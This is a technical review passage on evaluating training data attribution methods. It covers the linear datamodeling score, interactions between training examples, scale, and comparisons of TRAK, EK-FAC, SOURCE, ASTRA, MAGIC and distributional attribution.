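Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS evaluates explanations of a training procedure, while methods such as TracIn try to explain one particular trained model. Correcting the score doesn't make an individual training run more predictable. MAGIC addresses this by holding the randomness of training fixed.

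### Interactions between examples

The LDS adds up scores, which assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Near-duplicates violate this assumption because removing either of two copies may change little, while removing both changes a lot.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, study when effects add up. They treat the output as a function of which examples are in the training set, and split it into a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the largest groups. They prove that the best linear datamodel consists of the constant and the single-example terms. Its mean squared error is the total weight of everything else,

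$$\sum_{|S|\ge 2} \hat f_S^{\,2},$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the coefficient of the term for the group of examples $S$.

Saunshi and colleagues estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. They train networks on pairs of training subsets that overlap by different amounts and measure how closely the outputs agree. As the overlap falls, terms for large groups stop contributing to the agreement sooner than terms for single examples, so the rate at which agreement declines shows how much the interactions contribute to the output. The number of networks needed depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the training set.

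For almost half of 1,000 test examples, interactions made up less than 10% of the output's mean square. This is weaker support for additivity than it seems, because the mean square includes the output's average level. The percentage is therefore almost bound to be small for any example that networks get confidently right or wrong, and the linear fit looked best on those examples. The LDS, by contrast, depends only on how outputs vary around their average.

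The choice of output also matters. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is an S-shaped logistic function of how many examples from some related set are in the training data. When most of them are present, removing one has almost no effect, but removing many can push the probability close to zero, so the individual effects add up to far less than the effect of the group. The log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples, so on that scale the individual effects add up exactly. This is an argument for predicting margins or log-odds, as datamodels and TRAK do for classifiers. It doesn't cover tests that use the loss, which are common for language and diffusion models.

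*Concept-TRAK* describes a similar threshold in image generation. In CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, many attributes appear in over half of the pictures, and the effect of removing pictures with an attribute rises sharply once enough have been removed. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept. This avoids the threshold but, as with the facts in the mT5 experiment, doesn't establish that those images influenced the output.

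Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a small example in which additive scores fail. There are four groups of training data, and training succeeds only if it includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value (its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the groups) is 1/4. Every pair of groups therefore gets a predicted value of 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because the predictions are all equal and can't rank the pairs.

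Other additive scores can't solve the problem either. The two failing pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, have the same combined score as the two successful pairs, 1–3 and 2–4, so no choice of scores can put both successful pairs above both failing ones.

Their own datamodel allows for interactions. With $d$ groups there are $2^d$ possible subsets, and an unrestricted model needs as many coefficients. Heidari and colleagues use a sum of a few products instead:

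$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j\big),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if group $j$ is in the training set and 0 if not. Each product has only $2d$ parameters but can represent an interaction among all $d$ groups. A second version, called a tensor train, links the groups in a chain of small matrices.

To see what the linear datamodeling score (LDS) misses, researchers fitted several datamodels to an arithmetic reasoning task with eight groups of training data. They graded each datamodel twice on the same held-out subsets, once with the LDS, using Shapley values as the scores, and once by the rank correlation of its direct predictions.

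| Datamodel | LDS | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The four models have almost the same LDS, although the three nonlinear ones predict about twice as well as the linear one. On a version with 24 groups, the tensor train's squared prediction error after 1,024 observed subsets was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's.

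Heidari and colleagues designed these tasks to contain strong interactions, with some groups teaching the same rule and others rules that are useful only together. The advantage was smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on combinations of facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in held-out results and the sum-of-products model 67%. On a news classification task, simpler nonlinear models estimated each group's contribution better overall. These experiments use at most a few dozen groups, whereas the usual LDS test draws random halves of thousands of examples. Any large set of similar examples keeps close to half its members in each of these halves, which probably hides many interactions.

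The LDS is still a fair way to compare TRAK with EK-FAC, since both give one score per example and have the same limit. For a datamodel with interactions, the natural test is how well its direct predictions match the outputs of retrained models.

### Scale

The LDS is practical only for models that researchers have enough compute to train many times. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that tests of this kind typically take hundreds or thousands of retrainings, too many for tuning a method's settings in practice. *Concept-TRAK* estimates that training one barely adequate text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so training 64 would take over 500.

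One response is to use a test that needs less compute. *LoRIF* (2026) recommends the tail-patch score for models too large to retrain. This score measures how much more likely the target text becomes after the finished model is updated with one gradient step on the training examples ranked highest for a query. Where computing the LDS was also feasible, the two scores rose together across attribution methods, with one exception. But a single step from the finished weights is much closer to what influence functions are built to predict than to retraining, so the agreement may not hold for larger models. The Bergson library offers a retrieval test on made-up facts for models too large to retrain, but this test also doesn't establish cause.

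Another response is to retrain small models and assume that large ones react to data in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on each of ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from automatic data-selection methods. They compared losses on six test sets to see whether the datasets that helped or hurt small models did the same for large ones.

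The small models' losses mostly predicted those of the large models. Losses from models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, explained at least 97% of the variation in the large models' losses on four of the six test sets. The figure was 89% on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and 65% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, were unreliable predictors on SQuAD and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Small models could predict large models' losses well even on tasks where their own answers were no better than guessing.

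These high figures come from ten very different datasets. Predicting the difference between two random halves of the same dataset, as the LDS requires, is harder. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution directly by computing TRAK scores on small image networks and checking them against retrained large ones. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. This shows that small networks recover most of what TRAK can predict about large ones. But because 0.21 is low to begin with, it doesn't show that the two respond alike in every other way.

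The small substitute model also needs a design similar to the target model's. For a ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs, Zhang and colleagues got an LDS of 0.32 by computing TRAK scores on the same architecture and 0.21 with a tiny ResNet that had 1.5% as many parameters. ResNet-18, which is over twice the size of ResNet-9, gave only 0.10. A deeper version of ResNet-9 with about as many parameters as ResNet-18 gave 0.28. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

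## TRAK and EK-FAC on the same test, and the response of Ilyas and Engstrom

The 2023 papers that introduced TRAK and applied EK-FAC to language models did not compare the two methods. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave both the same LDS test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which introduced their own method, SOURCE. For each task they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained between 5 and 100 networks on each half. They tested every attribution method with scores from one trained model and again with scores from ten.

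The table gives their results for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The model was a small fully connected network trained on about a tenth of the images.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

EK-FAC did better with one model than TRAK did with ten. Influence functions had trailed far behind TRAK in Park and colleagues' comparison, but they used only the last layer there. EK-FAC uses nearly the whole network, as TRAK does. Bae and colleagues also tried a simple relative of datamodels, which compares the average output of networks trained with and without each example. It scored 0.11 after 512 training runs.

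### Two approximations of one formula

Bae and colleagues classify both TRAK and influence functions as "implicit differentiation" methods. Both treat the final weights as a minimum of the loss and estimate how that minimum would move if the data changed. Park and colleagues noted that an influence function that uses the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix gives much the same formula as TRAK. The methods differ mostly in how they make that matrix manageable. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection, while EK-FAC assumes the matrix has a simple structure.

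TRAK and EK-FAC use such similar formulas that their settings can decide which ranks higher. TRAK's default damping is zero. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reports that TRAK does poorly with little damping when the compressed gradients have many dimensions, such as 8,192. With well-chosen damping, more dimensions raise the LDS. This explains why the LDS fell in the TRAK paper as the number of dimensions grew.

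Bae and colleagues left TRAK's damping at zero and used 4,096 dimensions for roughly 6,000 FashionMNIST images. The matrix TRAK inverts may then have been close to singular, so TRAK could probably score higher than it does in the table. They also gave EK-FAC almost no damping, to match TRAK. The hyperparameter study didn't include EK-FAC, but raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for another version of influence functions. The ranking in the table could therefore change with tuning.

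The hyperparameter study proposes a way to choose the damping without retraining. The method computes a ratio, always between 0 and 1, from the trained model's gradients and picks the damping at which the ratio averages 0.5. TRAK generally had a much better LDS with this damping than with zero damping.

### How SOURCE follows the course of training

Unrolled differentiation, unlike implicit differentiation, takes account of how training reached the final weights. If an example $z$ in a training batch is given slightly more weight, the optimizer's step shifts the parameters a little further against the gradient of $z$. Each later step multiplies that extra shift by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. The shift therefore fades in directions where the loss curves sharply and persists where the loss is flat. Adding up the contributions from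 every step that used $z$ gives the effect of $z$ on the final weights.

The exact calculation needs the weights from every step. In 2024, the largest network for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE needs only a handful of saved checkpoints, six in most of their experiments. It divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient $\bar g_z$ and average Hessian $\bar H$ as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps, the estimated effect of removing $z$ on the weights at the end of the segment is

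$$\frac{1}{n}\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_z .$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, this multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. The factor is about $1/\sigma$ where curvature is high and about $\eta K$ where it is close to zero. A damped influence function uses the simpler factor $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$, which behaves much the same way when $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. SOURCE with one segment is therefore roughly an influence function whose damping reflects the length of training. With several segments, SOURCE also accounts for how later training erases earlier effects. It uses EK-FAC for the Hessians and takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC alone, because it repeats the work at each checkpoint.

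SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task with one model, and on all but CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 with ten. Even on that task, it was best at finding training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a test image. SOURCE was particularly strong when training stopped early. In tests on partly corrupted datasets, with only three passes through the data, EK-FAC fell behind TracIn. In these tests and in others where training had two stages, SOURCE with one model usually beat its rivals with ten.

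Bae and colleagues gave no TRAK score for the language-modeling task, GPT-2 on WikiText-2, because they had no public implementation of TRAK for language modeling.

Every method's score dropped sharply when the retrained networks were missing just one example instead of half the data, probably because training noise obscured the effect of a single example. Bae and colleagues also tested linear models, where they could avoid this noise by computing the exact minimum. For these models, influence functions predicted the effect of removing even a single example well.

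### Better curvature estimates

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested how much accuracy EK-FAC's simplifications cost. Grosse and Bae are among the authors. Their method, ASTRA, takes EK-FAC's answer as a starting point and corrects it. The quantity it needs is the vector $x$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)x=g_q$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix and $g_q$ is the query gradient. Each step measures how far the current $x$ is from solving the equation and adjusts it:

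$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[g_q-(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,x_k\big].$$

Here $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation of $G$, $\tilde G_k$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random batch, and $\alpha$ is a step size. LiSSA makes similar corrections without $P$ and can need thousands of steps, while ASTRA usually converged within 200. EK-FAC's errors affect how fast ASTRA converges but not what it converges to.

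Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 with ensembling. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a standard test of attribution methods, where ensembled ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, and EK-FAC needs two extra assumptions for convolutional layers. The 0.6 is not comparable with TRAK's 0.271 from 2023, because Wang and colleagues trained on only 3,072 images and averaged 50 retrainings per subset.

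They also tried eight projection sizes for TRAK on this task and found 512 dimensions best. In the SOURCE comparison, TRAK had used 20,480 dimensions with ResNet-9.

ASTRA's gains seem to conflict with the 2022 paper by Bae, Ng and colleagues, which found that solver error was a small part of the mismatch with retraining. But they removed single examples, whose effects are hard to separate from noise. The LDS uses large groups and averages many runs, which reduces the noise, so solver error probably matters more. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that ignoring directions of low curvature substantially reduced the LDS. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect because it acts as extra damping. This may explain some of the poor results for influence functions in earlier work.

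### MAGIC and single-model attribution

Even a perfect calculation of average behavior cannot predict one random training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, start from this limit. Let $w$ list the weight of each training example, let $f(w)$ be the output after training with those weights, and let $\hat f(w)$ be a method's forecast. If training is random, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[f(w)].$$

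A better method can shrink the first term. The second is the variance between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can reduce because the data doesn't cause it.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by switching to single-model attribution, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data so that $f(w)$ has only one possible value for each $w$. The task is to predict how this particular model would have turned out if some training examples had been missing. They argue that people often want to know this, for example when they ask how a training example affected a model they already have.

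MAGIC then predicts the output with a straight-line approximation around the full dataset:

$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla f(\mathbf 1)\cdot(w-\mathbf 1),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ means that every example has full weight. Ilyas and Engstrom call the gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf 1)$ the exact influence function. It is the derivative of the actual training run, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK work from a formula that assumes training has reached a minimum. A derivative of this kind, taken with respect to a choice made before training, is called a metagradient.

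MAGIC finds this derivative by going backward through training, starting with the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights. At each step, it computes how each example in the batch affected the output through that step's weight update, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up these effects over all steps gives each training example a score. SOURCE approximates the same kind of derivative, averaged over batch orders.

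Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and others had published shortly before. REPLAY recomputes states as needed. For $T$ training steps, the memory grows only with $\log T$, and the total computation is about $T+T\log T$ steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC against TRAK and EK-FAC by removing random parts of the training data and retraining with the same randomness. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, which the LDS doesn't measure. The other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

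The score declined as more data was removed, with a visible drop at 20%. This would be expected of a straight-line approximation, which gets less accurate further from the full dataset. The usual LDS test removes half the data, so MAGIC's 0.96 can't be compared with TRAK's 0.271 or ASTRA's 0.6.

### How fair the comparison is

TRAK, with its ensembling, is meant to predict average behavior across training runs, so even a perfect forecast of that average would miss whatever is peculiar to a single run with fixed randomness. Vary and colleagues' noise formula can be used to estimate roughly how much this lowers the score. With one fresh random run per half-sized subset, a perfect forecast of the average would score only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10, but about 0.85 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. These figures don't transfer directly, because fixing the randomness reduces the noise and removing only 1% of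 the data weakens the signal. Still, they suggest that testing on a single run instead of the average explains some of the gap on CIFAR-10 and less of it in fine-tuning.

The settings of the other methods may account for more of the gap. An appendix to *MAGIC* explains how TRAK and EK-FAC work but doesn't give the damping, the projection size or the number of models averaged. These choices matter a lot, so existing methods might be able to do better than 0.25. ASTRA, which fixes EK-FAC's weakness on convolutional networks, came out three months after *MAGIC*. However, MAGIC was also far ahead of SOURCE and EK-FAC in the Bergson library's separate test on GPT-2.

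Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method would also solve the usual problem, because one could average its predictions over many seeds. They don't test this with MAGIC, though the result would be informative, since averaging removes the noise but not necessarily the error from curvature when half the data is missing.

MAGIC's main practical drawback is that every query needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on an A100, so the 2,000 queries that Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK would take about 500 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once, and each extra query then takes little more. For a single query, Ilyas and Engstrom say those two methods are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but Park and colleagues reported only 20 minutes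 for TRAK on CIFAR-10, so the ratio must depend heavily on the settings.

Training must also be smooth: a small change in the data weights must change the gradient $\nabla f$ only slightly. Otherwise a linear approximation is a poor predictor of what happens when an example is removed. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to stop the metagradients from blowing up. One can also train normally for a few hundred steps and start MAGIC's analysis from there, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's two language-model tests both concern fine-tuning, so they don't show that MAGIC could trace behavior to pretraining data, as Grosse and colleagues tried to do with EK-FAC.

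### What MAGIC makes of the 2022 critique

Ilyas and Engstrom cite the 2022 paper by Bae, Ng and colleagues mainly as evidence that existing estimates are inaccurate. They also accept its central point. In describing earlier work, they say that common approximations of the influence function can have an entirely different meaning for neural networks, and that this may explain the low scores in their own tests. They don't discuss the PBRF as a goal worth pursuing for its own sake.

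Ilyas and Engstrom keep retraining as the target and change the calculation. By design, MAGIC avoids four of the five sources of mismatch from the 2022 paper. It compares runs that begin from the same initial weights, so there is no warm-start gap. It doesn't assume that training has converged, and it needs no damping. It also has no solver error, because it doesn't have to invert a matrix approximately. The remaining source is linearization error, which is consistent with the decline in MAGIC's accuracy as more data is removed. However, MAGIC covers only a narrower kind of retraining, in which the randomness must stay the same.

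### Averaging the noise, fixing it or predicting it

Suppose every network trained with a certain image gives a query a margin of 2. Without the image, half of the networks give 0 and half give 4. The average is 2 in both cases, so a perfect datamodel would estimate no effect. Single-model attribution would measure a change of −2 or +2, depending on the run. A developer couldn't learn from either result that removing the image makes training less predictable.

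Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. Depending on the purpose, one can measure that difference as a change in the mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. To estimate the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to shift each one by its predicted change. In a demonstration on a small regression dataset, the shifted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of retrained models.

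They also argue against fixing the random seed. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in the data may lead to very different weights even with the same seed. Removing one example can also shift the batch position of every later example. They report that influence functions do better on practical tasks when used to predict distributions rather than fixed-seed runs.

MAGIC's setup avoids much of this. It gives a removed example zero weight and leaves the batches otherwise unchanged, and its smoothness requirement rules out the chaotic cases. But a developer who deletes data and reruns an ordinary training script would not get such a controlled run. The average or distribution across runs is more useful for deciding what to put in the next training set, while fixing the randomness is better suited to explaining a model that already exists.

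Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who include Grosse, also give influence functions a new justification. They prove that if the learning rate decays suitably and the weights settle at a local minimum, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function at that minimum, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof has other technical conditions but doesn't require a convex loss. On this view, influence functions do give some information about retraining if training runs long enough, which is consistent with SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC in networks whose training stopped early.
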